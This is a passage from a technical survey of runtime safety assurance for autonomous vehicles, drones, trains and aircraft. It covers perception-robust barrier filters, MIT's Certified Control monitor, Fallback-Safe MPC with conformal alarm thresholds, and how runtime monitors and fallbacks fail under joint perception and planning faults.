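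In the second test, a learned model trained on 800 images with noisy labels estimated position and tilt from a virtual camera's images. The ordinary filter again failed, with a largest estimation error of 0.183. The robust filter's margin again kept the Segway safe, but the largest error in that run was 0.201, just above the assumed bound of 0.2, so the theorem does not cover it. The researchers had also estimated the constants in the condition from a grid of sample states, which can miss the steepest changes.

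### Certifying or learning the bound

A later paper, *GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026), tries to obtain the bound while the vehicle is moving by using neural network verification. For each camera image, a verification tool computes the range of estimates the network could produce if an attacker had changed every pixel by up to a given amount. The filter then looks for a command that is safe for the whole range. In a simulation, an aircraft taxied at 5 m/s and had to stay within 10 m of the runway's centreline. The filter kept it on the runway under an attack on its 8-by-16-pixel images that otherwise steered it off. Each step took about 0.03 seconds.

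The tool bounds only the effect of changed pixels. The network's error on unchanged images is still an assumption, which developers have to check after training. GUARDIAN also needs a direction that is safe for every possible state. On the runway, that direction is back towards the centreline, but in front of an obstacle, the safe direction may be left for some possible states and right for others.

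Rober, Jia and How (2026), in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, found that a vehicle using GUARDIAN often stalled in front of an obstacle for this reason and sometimes collided. Their new filter learns how much margin to subtract for a given estimate and error bound. They simulated 1,000 quadrotor flights past an obstacle with each filter. At the larger of two reported error levels, 17.7% of the flights with an ordinary barrier filter were unsafe, while none of those with the learned margin were.

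The researchers also tested a four-legged robot whose own position estimate drifted by up to 18% of the distance travelled, and added a sideways error of 15 cm. The robot avoided both obstacles in seven of ten trials with the ordinary filter and in all ten with the learned one. If the two filters were equally good, all three collisions would happen with the ordinary one about one time in ten. The learned margin carries no formal guarantee, and the researchers had set the error bound to cover the errors they expected, so these results show only how the filter performed within a bound known in advance.

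In *ATOM-CBF*, Yun and Azizan (2025) consider inputs unlike the training data, for which a fixed error bound can fail badly. Their filter's safety margin grows with the perception network's uncertainty score. They trained a small simulated car's perception on round obstacles and tested it on much larger squares, triangles and stars, running each filter 1,000 times.

| Filter | Collided | Got stuck | Reached the goal |
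| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary barrier filter | 18.0% | 18.4% | 63.6% |
| Adaptive margin, single network | 0% | 3.9% | 96.1% |
| Adaptive margin, several networks compared | 0% | 66.3% | 33.7% |

The single-network version looks best, but its margin covered the true distance to the obstacle only about 21% of the time. The barrier theorem therefore cannot explain the absence of collisions, because its main assumption was usually false. The filter also uses slack, and Yun and Azizan describe their safety assurances as empirical.

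### Sensor and actuator faults together

In *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025) prove a guarantee that covers measurement and actuator errors at the same time. They treat a measurement error as a command error, because it makes the filter issue a command suited to a slightly different state. A single limit then applies to the two errors combined.

In the wall example, a margin of 1 m/s gives the familiar rule *u* ≤ 0.5(*x̂* − 7). If the sensor reads *e* metres too high and the vehicle moves *d* m/s faster than commanded, the vehicle stays safe as long as 0.5*e* + *d* ≤ 1. The filter therefore tolerates an overestimate of 2 m alone, an excess speed of 1 m/s alone, or 1 m and 0.5 m/s together. On the sloping ground, where the excess speed is 0.2 m/s, the largest safe overestimate is 1.6 m. With perception error on one axis and actuator error on the other,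 the envelope of tolerated errors is a triangle.

Their theorem also covers errors beyond the budget, up to a second threshold. For these errors, the vehicle stays within a somewhat larger set. In the earlier case of a slope and a 2 m overestimate, for example, it stays at least 4.6 m from the wall. Dean and colleagues' theorem gives no such guarantee. In one of Nanayakkara and colleagues' simulations, which started just outside the safe set, the state grew without limit under the measurement-robust filter once the error was large enough.

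However, the general theorem depends more on the planner than the wall example suggests. The size of the command error depends on how sharply the filtered command changes with the estimate, which depends partly on how the planner responds to the estimate. A faulty planner may respond so strongly to small changes that a smaller measurement error uses up the budget, or it may make the filtered command jump, in which case the theorem does not apply.

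Other filters assume a limit on the number of faulty sensors instead of the size of the error. In *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks*, Tan, Ong and colleagues (2025) prove safety for vehicles with redundant sensors, some of which an attacker controls. A second paper, *Secure Safety Filter* (2025), also allows bounded noise on the remaining sensors and applies the method to a drone.

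A simple version for the wall would use three distance sensors and take the middle reading. If two of them are accurate to within 2 m, the middle reading is too, whatever the third reports. The rule *u* ≤ 0.5(*x̂* − 7) then covers any planner fault combined with one sensor that is wrong by any amount, including one that misses the wall and reports 100 m. But if fog makes two sensors miss the wall, the middle reading is 100 m, and the filter lets the vehicle drive on.

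## Certified Control: leaving both perception and planning outside the trusted base

When perception misses an obstacle, a safety filter has nothing to react to and lets the car drive on. Certified Control makes braking the default. The driving software has to submit evidence that each action is safe, and a small monitor brakes if the evidence is missing or inadequate. Daniel Jackson's group at MIT developed the design with the Toyota Research Institute. *Certified Control for Self-Driving Cars* (Jackson, DeCastro and colleagues, 2019) introduced it at a workshop, and *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) added a verified monitor and tests on a model car.

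The strategy is to shrink the trusted base, so that engineers have less to verify. Certified Control leaves both perception and planning outside it.

### Why the group rejected a classic safety controller

According to *Certified Perception for Autonomous Cars*, by Guajardo, Bryan and colleagues, driverless cars more often fail by missing an obstacle or misreading lane markings than by miscalculating a stopping distance. The paper cites a study by Boggs and colleagues of nearly 160,000 disengagements, in which a test car's automated driving ended and a human took over. Perception directly caused 21% of them. Guajardo and colleagues attribute another 53% to perception indirectly, but this is weaker evidence because it includes failures that perception may only have influenced.

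A Simplex monitor shares the planner's perception, so it does not protect against perception faults. Jackson and colleagues considered giving the monitor a simple perception system of its own, as Perception Simplex later did, but decided against it. They want a monitor that is simple enough to verify, brakes only when necessary and prevents collisions in a wide range of conditions, and they argue that a monitor with its own perception cannot meet all three requirements.

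The main example is snow. Snowflakes reflect LiDAR beams, so a monitor that reads LiDAR data directly has to distinguish them from obstacles, and software that does this well is hard to verify. A simple monitor could brake whenever at least 10% of the points ahead are close, but it would miss a motorcycle that blocks less than 10% of the beams. With a much lower threshold, the car would brake for falling snow on an empty road.

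The example does not rule out a simple detector for milder conditions, such as the geometric detector of Perception Simplex in clear weather.

### What a certificate contains

Certified Control relies on the fact that checking a solution is often much easier than finding one. The driving software can use any algorithm, including a neural network, to find evidence for its proposed action. It then submits a certificate containing the action, some sensor data and, if necessary, an interpretation of that data, such as the position of the lane lines. The sensor signs its data cryptographically, so the driving software can choose which readings to submit but cannot alter or invent any.

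In the 2019 paper's example, a car that can brake at 5 m/s² is travelling at 10 m/s, 100 m behind another car. The driving software plans to speed up to 20 m/s, which would raise the stopping distance from 10 m to 40 m. It sends the monitor a signed speed reading, a few signed LiDAR points on the car ahead, the claimed distance of 100 m and the proposed speed. The monitor checks that the signatures are valid and recent, that no point is closer than 100 m, and that the car could stop within that distance.

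A few points are weak evidence, because an obstacle could stand between the beams. The 2021 version therefore also limits the gaps between points.

### A certificate for a clear road

The group built this certificate for driving straight ahead in snow. The master's thesis *"Certified Control" Safety Architecture for Autonomous Vehicles* (Richmond, 2020) gives the most detailed account. The procedure has six steps.

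1. The LiDAR scans the scene and signs each point together with the time.
2. The driving software discards points with few neighbours, which are probably snowflakes.
3. From the remaining points it selects a small set that covers the lane. In one of Richmond's tests, this reduced more than 25,000 points to about 70.
4. The monitor checks the signatures and times, and checks that every point is at least the stopping distance away.
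5. The monitor checks that the points span a rectangle as wide as the lane and about as tall as a vehicle, and that no gap between neighbouring points exceeds a fixed limit.
6. If every check succeeds, the car drives on. Otherwise the monitor brakes.

Each LiDAR point is physical evidence that the straight line from the sensor to that point is empty. An obstacle within the stopping distance that was both wider and taller than the permitted gaps could not fit between the beams, so at least one beam would hit it and produce a point that is too close. The monitor would then reject the certificate. An accepted certificate therefore rules out any obstacle of that size within the stopping distance.

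Richmond illustrates this with a mailbox 1 m tall and 25 cm wide, standing 10 m ahead of a car that needs more than 10 m to stop. If the driving software submits any of the points on the mailbox, the distance check fails. If it leaves them all out, the certificate has a hole and the gap check fails. If it submits only points to one side of the mailbox, they do not span the lane.

The permitted gaps are angles, so they widen with distance. One setting rules out obstacles at least 3.5 cm wide at 3.7 m, but only those at least 90 cm wide at 96 m, the stopping distance at 70 miles per hour. Richmond notes that this would rule out a car but not a motorcycle, though the sensor on the model car could not rule out even a car at that distance. Its 16 rows of beams are 2° apart, or about 3.4 m at 96 m, and the theorem covers only obstacles taller than the gap between rows.

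### The proof and the tests

The monitor for this certificate has 32 lines of code, while the software that produces the certificate has 2,162, most of them in general-purpose libraries. Jackson and colleagues proved by hand that the monitor's code performs the checks correctly. They also used an automated prover to confirm the central lemma for every number of points from 3 to 99. The lemma is that any stretch of the lane wider than the permitted gap contains a point.

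The proof takes the permitted gap and the stopping distance as given, and the 2021 specification includes both in the certificate. If the driving software could set these values, it could make the permitted gap as wide as the lane, and the verified code would accept a certificate for a blocked road. The guarantee therefore depends on using values that the designers fixed in advance, as Richmond's monitor does.

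The group tested the monitor on a one-tenth-scale car. When they dropped paper confetti in front of it to simulate snow, the driving software left out the confetti and the monitor accepted the certificate. They then hung plastic cables in front of the car to represent fallen branches and altered the driving software to discard the cables as snow. The monitor found the resulting hole and rejected the certificate. The papers do not report the number of trials, so the tests show that the mechanism can work but not how reliably.

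The monitor can keep up with the LiDAR. In Richmond's measurements, it took 0.6 ms per certificate, while the LiDAR produced a scan every 50 ms. Signing and verifying 100 points took 1.4 ms with a simple scheme in which the sensor and the monitor share a secret, but about 500 ms with RSA, a common public-key method. The group had not built signing into the car, so its tests still relied on the driving software to pass on the points unaltered.

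### A certificate for lane lines

The clear-road certificate assumes that the car knows where its lane is. A second certificate, for the lane's position, contains a signed camera image, two curves for the lane lines and a formula for converting between the camera's view and a view from above. The monitor first checks that the curves are parallel and the right distance apart, which is 12 feet on an American freeway. It then looks for bright lines and edges in the image and checks that they match the curves.

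These checks would catch the misplaced lane line in the motorcycle example for Synergistic Simplex, because the line makes a 3.5 m lane appear only 2.5 m wide. They would not catch two parallel tar seams mistaken for lane lines if the seams were the right distance apart. The untrusted software also supplies the conversion formula, and a wrong formula could make wrong curves match the image.

Jackson and colleagues ran the monitor on recorded drives with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. It caught several lane-detection failures, all of which openpilot corrected by itself within a few seconds. The monitor also rejected some correct lanes because a line had faded or a queue of cars hid it. Each check took 0.18 seconds on average, which they consider too slow for a production car.

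The monitor also detected all four malicious versions of the driving software that were written to test it. These versions submitted wrong lane lines, altered images, old images or nothing at all. The monitor rejects any image more than 0.8 seconds old, and it stops the car if no certificate arrives for 0.8 seconds.

A third certificate deals with false lane lines above the road, such as sunlight reflected along a concrete barrier. It adds LiDAR points to show that the lines lie on the ground. In a test with one line of tape on the floor and the other on a raised platform, the monitor rejected the lane. However, the software that locates the ground was still part of the trusted base. Richmond designed a further certificate for the ground, but it sometimes took more than 20 seconds to produce.

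### Why joint faults are inside the envelope

The clear-road theorem makes no assumption about how the driving software chose its action or its evidence. If perception misses an obstacle and the planner accelerates towards it, the monitor still brakes because no valid certificate exists. It also brakes if perception reports the obstacle and the planner ignores it, a case Perception Simplex does not cover. If the software crashes and submits nothing, the time limit triggers the brakes.

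The set F therefore contains every combination of obstacle-detection and planning faults, however large. Of the 16 combinations of healthy and faulty stages in the driving chain, the theorem covers the four in which sensors and control are healthy. Lane detection is a partial exception because a lane fault can make the software certify the wrong stretch of road. The lane certificate makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

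As with Simplex, safety over a whole trip requires that each accepted certificate leave enough room to brake if the next one fails. The certified distance must include the distance the car travels during delays. If the clear-road monitor used the same 0.8-second limits as the lane monitor, in the worst case it would accept a scan that is 0.8 seconds old and then wait another 0.8 seconds before braking. At 20 m/s, the car covers 32 m in those 1.6 seconds. With brakes that deliver 8 m/s², the certificate would therefore have to show 57 m of clear road instead of 25 m.

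### Faults and hazards outside the envelope

A signature proves that a reading came from the sensor, but not that the reading is correct. Richmond notes that signatures do not protect against someone placing reflective surfaces on the road to deflect the beams. The brakes and the low-level controller that operates them also remain in the trusted base.

A dark car that returns no echo to the LiDAR is a harder case. Guajardo and colleagues state the principle that only the presence of readings should count as evidence, never their absence. Under this principle, the dark car leaves a gap in the certificate, and the monitor brakes. But on an empty road, many beams hit nothing within range, so the monitor would brake there too. Their later certificate therefore records such beams as points at infinite distance. This seems to give up the principle, because the dark car would then look like empty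 road.

A certificate can also pass while the road is blocked. The 2019 paper describes a trailer loaded with pipes, where some beams pass through the pipes and make the trailer appear further away than it is. This is easier because the software chooses 70 points out of 25,000, so it can submit only the few beams that got through. Narrow obstacles cause a similar problem. Suppose a sensor has enough rows of beams but permits gaps of 90 cm at 96 m, and a motorcycle 80 cm wide is standing in the lane. A car travelling at 70 miles per hour can keep producing valid certificates until it is about 85 m away. If the 96 m stopping distance is all braking, the car then hits the motorcycle at about 10 m/s.

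Other hazards do not appear in the certificate. The 2019 paper lists boulders rolling towards the road, a slippery surface and a collapsed stretch of road. The clear-road certificate also contains no speeds, so it cannot rule out a vehicle entering the lane while the car is braking.

### Needless stops and missing certificates

The monitor brakes whenever a valid certificate is missing, even if the planned action is safe. The cause may be a bug in the software that assembles the certificate, or a harmless object such as a paper bag, which the monitor cannot distinguish from a rock. Jackson and colleagues think it reasonable to stop a car whose software has failed, but they acknowledge that stopping is sometimes risky. In their 2019 paper, they suggest letting the monitor read some sensors directly to check, for example, whether a lorry is close behind, which would bring some perception back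 into the trusted base.

Driving in traffic also needs a certificate with more information. The clear-road version does not account for speeds, so the car must be able to stop before reaching the current position of the car ahead. This more than doubled the minimum gap in the RSS example. Guajardo and colleagues therefore group the LiDAR points into objects and give each object a velocity, and their monitor checks that each group is plausible as a single object and far enough away. They tried this in four simulated scenes, including one with a bicycle crossing the road, but the checks do not yet allow for sensor noise. The checks also need a signed velocity for every point, which most LiDARs cannot measure.

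Jackson and colleagues have not written certificates for lane changes, junctions or traffic lights. They see a more basic limit with networks that turn sensor data directly into driving commands, because such networks output no reasons that a monitor could check. This matters less for showing that the road is clear, since a separate untrusted program could look for suitable LiDAR points. For a decision such as giving way at a junction, someone would first have to define what counts as adequate evidence.

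### Later work on trains and robots

*Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (Roßbach and Leuschel, 2023) applies the idea to shunting signs for driverless trains. Its checker looks for the expected shapes at the expected angle in each sign a neural network reports. In tests of three networks on 28,283 generated images, the checker reduced false detections from 3,545–5,944 per network to at most three, but it also rejected 10–15% of the correct detections.

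In *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control*, Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues (2024) then put the checker into a simulated train. A separate safety shield used a map of signal positions and stopped the train if it detected no signal where the map showed one. The table shows the results of 500 runs per setup, all with the shield.

| Signs checked | False detections | Correct detections | Safe runs |
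| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20,611 | 9,155 | 82.8% |
| All except stop signs | 20,993 | 8,929 | 80.4% |
| All | 0 | 2,094 | 63.0% |

Checking every sign removed all false detections but made the train less safe. In some runs, a signal changed to stop after the train had detected it as clear, and the checker wrongly rejected the new detection, so the train ran past the signal. A rejected certificate makes the car brake in the MIT design, but it makes the train ignore the sign, which is dangerous if the sign means stop.

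*Anytime-Valid Sequential Verification for Sensing-Efficient Robot Navigation under Perception Uncertainty* (November 2026) describes a navigation method that keeps the safer default and also allows for sensor noise. The robot divides its map into cells and adds up evidence from successive scans until it can certify a cell as free. If the cells it needs for its next move are still uncertified, it scans again, and after a set number of scans it stops.

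Certified Control appears to have remained a research project. Toyota Research Institute and MIT applied for a patent in 2019, but MIT CSAIL's project page, *An Interlock for Self Driving Cars*, last updated in April 2022, describes tests only on recorded drives, in simulation and on the model car.

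## Fallback-Safe MPC: detecting that perception has left its bounds

A Certified Control car brakes unless its software can show that the road is clear. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) take the opposite approach in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*. Their controller relies on perception until there is a sign that it has failed. They assume that perception errors normally stay within a known bound. An anomaly detector watches for larger errors, and when it raises an alarm, the vehicle switches to a fallback that does not use the failed perception. They tested the controller on simulated drones and aircraft.

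The planner has to keep a safe fallback available at all times, even while perception works, because detecting a failure quickly is not enough. If a drone loses its vision over a busy road and can only land, it will land on the road however quickly the detector responds.

### Keeping a fallback available

At each time step, model predictive control (MPC) uses a model of the vehicle to predict its motion over the next few seconds and find the best sequence of commands that satisfies a list of constraints. It carries out only the first command, then takes a new measurement and plans again.

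In the paper's main test, an aircraft taxis along a runway at about 5 m/s and must stay within 6 m of the centreline. A neural network uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's heading and distance from the centreline. If the network fails, only the speed measurement remains, and the fallback is to brake to a stop.

Fallback-Safe MPC computes two plans at each step, and both begin with the same command. The normal plan is designed to reach the goal. The fallback plan must keep the vehicle safe using only the measurements still available after a perception failure, and it must end in a recovery set. This is a set of states where the vehicle can safely remain without the failed perception, such as stopped on the runway or, for a drone, landed in a field. The fallback plan must work for every perception error within the bound and every disturbance, such as wind, that the designers allowed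 for.

For the aircraft, the bound on perception error was 1.3 m in distance and 7° in heading. Suppose the network puts the aircraft 2 m from the centreline, pointing 5° away from it, and braking takes 10 m. In the worst case, the aircraft is actually 3.3 m out and pointing 12° away. It would drift another 2.1 m sideways while braking and stop 5.4 m from the centreline, which is safe. At an estimated distance of 3 m, it could stop 6.4 m from the centreline, so the planner has to steer back or slow down before the aircraft gets there.

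At run time, the controller repeats three steps:

1. The detector gives the latest image an anomaly score.
2. If the score is below a threshold, the planner computes both plans, and the vehicle carries out their shared first command.
3. If the score reaches the threshold, the vehicle carries out the rest of the fallback plan from the previous time step and then stays in the recovery set.

Step 3 does not use the newest estimate because it may be wrong by any amount. The old plan is still valid, since the vehicle has just carried out the plan's first command.

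The safety proof is an induction, as it is for Simplex. If the vehicle has a valid fallback plan at one time step, it also has one at the next, which consists of the rest of that plan followed by the commands that hold the vehicle in the recovery set. The vehicle therefore stays safe if it starts with a valid fallback and the perception error stays within the bound until the alarm, however large the error becomes afterward.

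### Setting the threshold from past failures

The theorem holds only if the detector raises an alarm no later than the first time step at which the perception error leaves its bound. In the aircraft test, the detector was an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. It reconstructs unfamiliar images less accurately than images like those in its training data, so the reconstruction error can serve as the anomaly score. But there is no guarantee that a high score means a large perception error, or that a large perception error produces a high score.

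Conformal prediction, a statistical method, can still limit how often such a detector misses a failure. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) applied it to warning systems for robots and drivers, and Sinha and colleagues adapted that version.

Suppose developers have recorded 19 perception failures and the anomaly score at the start of each. The lowest score is 0.42, so they set the alarm to sound at 0.42 or above. The detector then misses a new failure only if the failure's score is lower than all 19 recorded scores. If the new failure comes from the same mix of situations as the recorded ones, each of the 20 failures is equally likely to have the lowest score. The probability of a miss is therefore one in 20, or 5%.

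This argument holds for any detector, even one whose scores have nothing to do with perception errors. With such a detector, the threshold would still catch 95% of failures, but it would also raise an alarm on about 95% of normal images. The quality of the detector affects only the number of false alarms.

With *n* recorded failures, the lowest miss probability the method can guarantee without always raising an alarm is 1/(*n* + 1). A 1% limit therefore requires at least 99 failures, and a limit of one in a million requires almost a million. Luo and colleagues found that slightly more than the minimum was sufficient in practice. In their tests on recorded traffic, about 50 dangerous situations were typically enough to keep misses within the limit, often with false alarms below 1%.

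The 5% is an average over all the sets of 19 failures the developers might have recorded. If all 19 scores happen to lie above the lowest tenth of possible failure scores, the threshold is too high and the detector misses more than 10% of failures. The chance of this is 0.9¹⁹, or about 14%. A conventional test would need 59 failures, all of them detected, to show a miss rate below 5% with 95% confidence.

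Misses may also come in clusters. Luo and colleagues point out that this matters little to one driver, who will rarely face more than one dangerous situation, but that a company with a large fleet could have many misses at once. They found little correlation between misses in their driving data.

Images from the same run are correlated too, which would normally invalidate the ranking argument. Sinha and colleagues avoid this by taking only one score from each calibration run, at the first step where the error exceeds the bound. If the detector would raise an alarm at that step, its scores for later images do not matter.

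### The end-to-end guarantee

The planning theorem and the miss probability together give a guarantee for a whole run:

probability that the vehicle stays safe ≥ 1 − *δ* − 1/(*n* + 1) − *d*

Here *δ* is the miss probability that the developers choose, and 1/(*n* + 1) allows for rounding. The last term, *d*, is the total variation distance between the distribution of recorded failures and the distribution of failures the vehicle will meet. It is the largest difference between the two distributions in the probability of any one event, so it is zero if they are the same and one if they do not overlap.

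With *δ* = 0.04 and 99 recorded failures, the vehicle stays safe with probability at least 95% if *d* is zero. If *d* is 0.3, this lower bound falls to 65%. If *d* is one, the formula gives a negative number, so there is no guarantee.

Sinha and colleagues prove that *d* is zero under two conditions. The environment must not change between calibration and use, and the developers must record the failures while running the same controller, with a supervisor that knows the true state and triggers the fallback at exactly the right moment. A simulator can provide such a supervisor, but on a real runway the supervisor would need a separate, more accurate positioning system.

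The formula is cautious in that it assumes perception will fail in every run. If perception fails in one run out of 1,000 and the detector misses 5% of failures, at most one run in 20,000 is unsafe. But calculating that figure requires knowing how often perception fails.

### The drone and aircraft simulations

Two simulations tested the planner with a drone that could move only up, down and sideways. Its camera located it to within 5 cm in each direction until the vision failed. After that, the position estimates were random. Orientation and velocity sensors kept working, and a perfect detector signalled the failure.

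In the first simulation, the drone was landing when its vision failed after 1.5 seconds. Fallback-Safe MPC had kept enough room to abort, so the drone climbed away to a safe height. With a standard robust controller, designed for perception errors that always stay within the bound, the drone kept using its estimates and crashed.

In the second, the drone had to cross a road it was not allowed to land on. Fallback-Safe MPC first kept a landing place on the near side within reach. It then slowed the drone down and crossed once it had found a plan that could reach the far side. A baseline controller that looked for a fallback only after the failure had to crash-land on the road.

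The aircraft simulation also tested the detector, using a perception network trained on 40,000 images from clear mornings. Each run had a one-in-three chance that darkness, rain, snow, blur or image noise would set in partway through. The threshold was set on 100 runs and tested on 900. The rate of missed failures stayed below the theoretical limit at every setting, and there were almost no false alarms even when that limit was 5%. With a limit of 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. In more than 80% of the runs in which it braked, it would have left the runway without the fallback.

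This is good evidence that the method works when its conditions hold and that it needs few failures. But the test runs used the same mix of weather as the calibration runs, so *d* was zero by design. The simulation does not show how the detector would respond to a type of failure missing from the calibration data.

### Which joint faults the guarantee covers

Unlike Simplex, Fallback-Safe MPC includes the planner in its trusted base. The table shows what the guarantee covers if the remaining sensors and the brakes work.

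| Perception error | Planner keeps a fallback available | Planner does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Within the bound | Safe | No guarantee |
| Beyond the bound, similar to recorded failures | Safe with the stated probability | No guarantee |
| Beyond the bound, unlike recorded failures | No useful guarantee | No guarantee |

The measurement-robust safety filter has nearly the opposite envelope, as it tolerates any planner fault but only small perception errors.

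A planner fault can go unnoticed until perception fails. In the road-crossing simulation, the baseline behaves like a planner whose fallback constraint has stopped working. The drone may cross the road without trouble while it can see, but when its vision fails over the road, no safe landing place is within reach, even though a perfect detector raises the alarm at once. Sinha and colleagues present this run as a reason to plan with a fallback, but it is also an example of a joint fault that their guarantee excludes.

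If the planner reports that it cannot find a valid pair of plans, the vehicle can start its last fallback, as it does in Sinha and colleagues' simulations. A planner that returns an invalid fallback without reporting a problem is more dangerous. Even a correct program may do this for vehicles with nonlinear dynamics, because the paper's method for them checks the fallback against only a random sample of disturbances and perception errors.

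A separate checker could take the planner out of the trusted base. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* gets its best results from a monitor that works outside the planner and rejects any command whose predicted consequences are unsafe. Here, the planner would submit both plans, and the checker would check whether the fallback is safe for every allowed error. If it is not, the vehicle would start the last approved fallback. The Fallback-Safe MPC paper does not propose this extension, and it would leave one weakness. A faulty planner may take the vehicle to places that the calibration runs never visited, where perception fails in different ways, so *d* would no longer be zero.

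*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) covers both types of fault without an alarm. Its perception component outputs a set of possible states that contains the true one with a chosen probability, and a shield allows only actions that are safe for every state in the set. Any planner can choose among the allowed actions. However, the probability applies to each observation separately. If each set had a 95% probability of containing the true state, and errors were independent, every set in a 100-step run would contain the true state only 0.6% of the time.

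An unfamiliar failure is a different kind of joint fault because it can affect perception and the detector together. Suppose a knock turns the aircraft's camera by 10°. The images still look like ordinary runway images, so the autoencoder may reconstruct them well and give them low scores. But the heading estimate is off by about 10°, which exceeds the 7° bound. If the calibration runs contained only bad weather and noise, they give no information about this fault. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other embodied systems, warns more generally that a shared failure of sensing, models or timing can invalidate both the permission to act and the assumptions behind the fallback.

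### One monitor for each assumption

The anomaly detector monitors one assumption of the safety theorem, that perception errors stay within the bound. In *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues propose monitoring all of a theorem's assumptions. Each monitor outputs a confidence that its assumption holds, and a formula combines these into a confidence that the theorem still applies. This combined confidence is a lower bound on the probability of safety, because a vehicle may stay safe even when an assumption fails.

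Their example is an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and avoids obstacles. The proof of its safety assumes that

- the vehicle is in one of the states that the verification covered,
- it moves as the model predicts,
- errors in the pipeline's position are bounded,
- errors in the distance to an obstacle are bounded,
- the detector misses no obstacles,
- the detector reports no false obstacles.

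The theorem always needs the first three assumptions. If the detector reports an obstacle, it also needs a bounded distance error and no false report. If the detector reports none, the only other assumption needed is the one about missed obstacles. The paper's printed formula swaps missed and false obstacles, but the explanation next to it matches the version given here. Leaving out irrelevant assumptions keeps the combined confidence from being needlessly low.

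The formula for combining the confidences must account for how the assumptions depend on one another. Ruchkin and colleagues note that assumptions about the same component are almost always correlated. A blurry sonar image, for example, can make the detector miss an obstacle and also get distances wrong. The table shows how dependence affects the combined confidence for two assumptions that each hold with probability 0.9.

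| How the two assumptions fail | Both hold | Both fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never together | 0.80 | 0 |
| Independently | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Always together | 0.90 | 0.10 |

If a theorem needs both assumptions, a designer who knows nothing about how they depend on each other can use 0.80, which is only slightly lower than the 0.81 from multiplying. But if the vehicle is safe as long as at least one assumption holds, as with a sensor and its backup, multiplying gives a failure probability of 0.01 when the true figure may be ten times as high.

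Ruchkin and colleagues suggest learning the dependence from training data and simulations, for instance as correlations or conditional probabilities. This is hardest for rare joint faults because the data contain few examples of them. Their paper sets out a plan and reports no tests of the combined monitor. The conformal threshold removes the need to estimate the dependence for one pair of faults, a perception failure and the detector missing it. The threshold is set from scores recorded during real perception failures, so the miss rate already reflects any tendency of the detector to fail together with perception.

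A confidence value is also of little use unless designers have decided what to do when it drops. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that they specify, for each monitored assumption, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who resolves the event. It adds that monitors themselves can fail, for instance through outdated information or too many alerts.

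### Bounded misses and bounded false alarms

Monitors that use conformal prediction differ in which error they limit. The monitors in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) and *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), both designed for learned robot controllers, set their thresholds from successful runs. Developers can collect such runs without breaking anything, but the resulting guarantee limits only false alarms, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it.

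The 2025 monitor raises an alarm only if two predictors both give a warning, one based on unusual images and the other on uncertainty about the next action. Requiring both warnings reduces false alarms but increases missed failures. If each predictor missed 10% of failures, the pair would miss between 10% and 20%, depending on how much their misses overlapped.

*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) calibrates its monitor on failures instead, which limits the miss rate. The monitor warns a quarter of a second before an aircraft exceeds a safety limit. The researchers repeated the calibration with ten datasets of 50 unsafe simulated flights each, and the miss rate on 500 further flights was below the theoretical limit.

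A valid threshold does not make the vehicle safe if the fallback is inadequate. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026) added a conformal safety margin and an emergency fallback to a learned cruise control. The car stayed safe in 149 of 180 runs, and in 170 with a version calibrated on whole runs. The paper claims no guarantee for either version and notes that the safety constraint can remain violated even after the fallback starts.

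### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

Several monitors help only if they catch different errors. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested this with a neural network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They used three monitors:

- The operating-conditions monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the range for a normal landing.
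- The image monitor checks whether brightness, saturation and two other properties of the image are within the range of the training images.
- The network monitor checks whether the network's internal values resemble those recorded during correct detections.

On 2,212 synthetic images, the network was wrong about 20.2% of the time under a strict standard that also counted poorly placed boxes as errors. The table's first two columns of figures are percentages of all images, and the last column is derived from the published results.

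| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct outputs rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image | 4.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Network | 4.0% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, since together they catch nearly as many errors (9.7%) as the sum of their separate results (12.7%). If the three monitors caught errors independently, together they would catch 10.2%, so they overlap slightly more than chance would predict.

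The combination is also barely better than rejecting images at random. It rejects 41% of all images and catches 9.7%, whereas rejecting the same number at random would catch 8.2%. Most of its safety gain comes from using the network less often. Dario and colleagues acknowledge that the monitors reject too many correct outputs for use in a safety-critical system.

They then added blur, fog, noise and other corruptions to the images. The operating-conditions monitor could not detect these, because the aircraft's position and attitude stayed the same. The image monitor often caught every error, but in several cases it did so by rejecting every image. With a medium level of one type of blur, the network was wrong on 38.6% of images, and the image and network monitors together caught less than a third of these errors.

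The network monitor did worst under the strongest noise, when the network was wrong on 81.6% of images. It rejected only 6% of the wrong outputs but 46% of the correct ones. Dario and colleagues explain that such a monitor is sensitive to whatever disturbs the network. Another likely reason is that the monitor examines the internal values behind each runway the network detects, so it has nothing to examine if the noise keeps the network from detecting any.

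## A simulation in which a better driver weakened its monitor

A monitor prevents accidents only if it works when the driving software fails, but the network monitor in the landing-aircraft test did worst when the network was wrong most often. It is hard to measure how often a monitor and the driving software fail together, because each failure is rare and joint failures are rarer.

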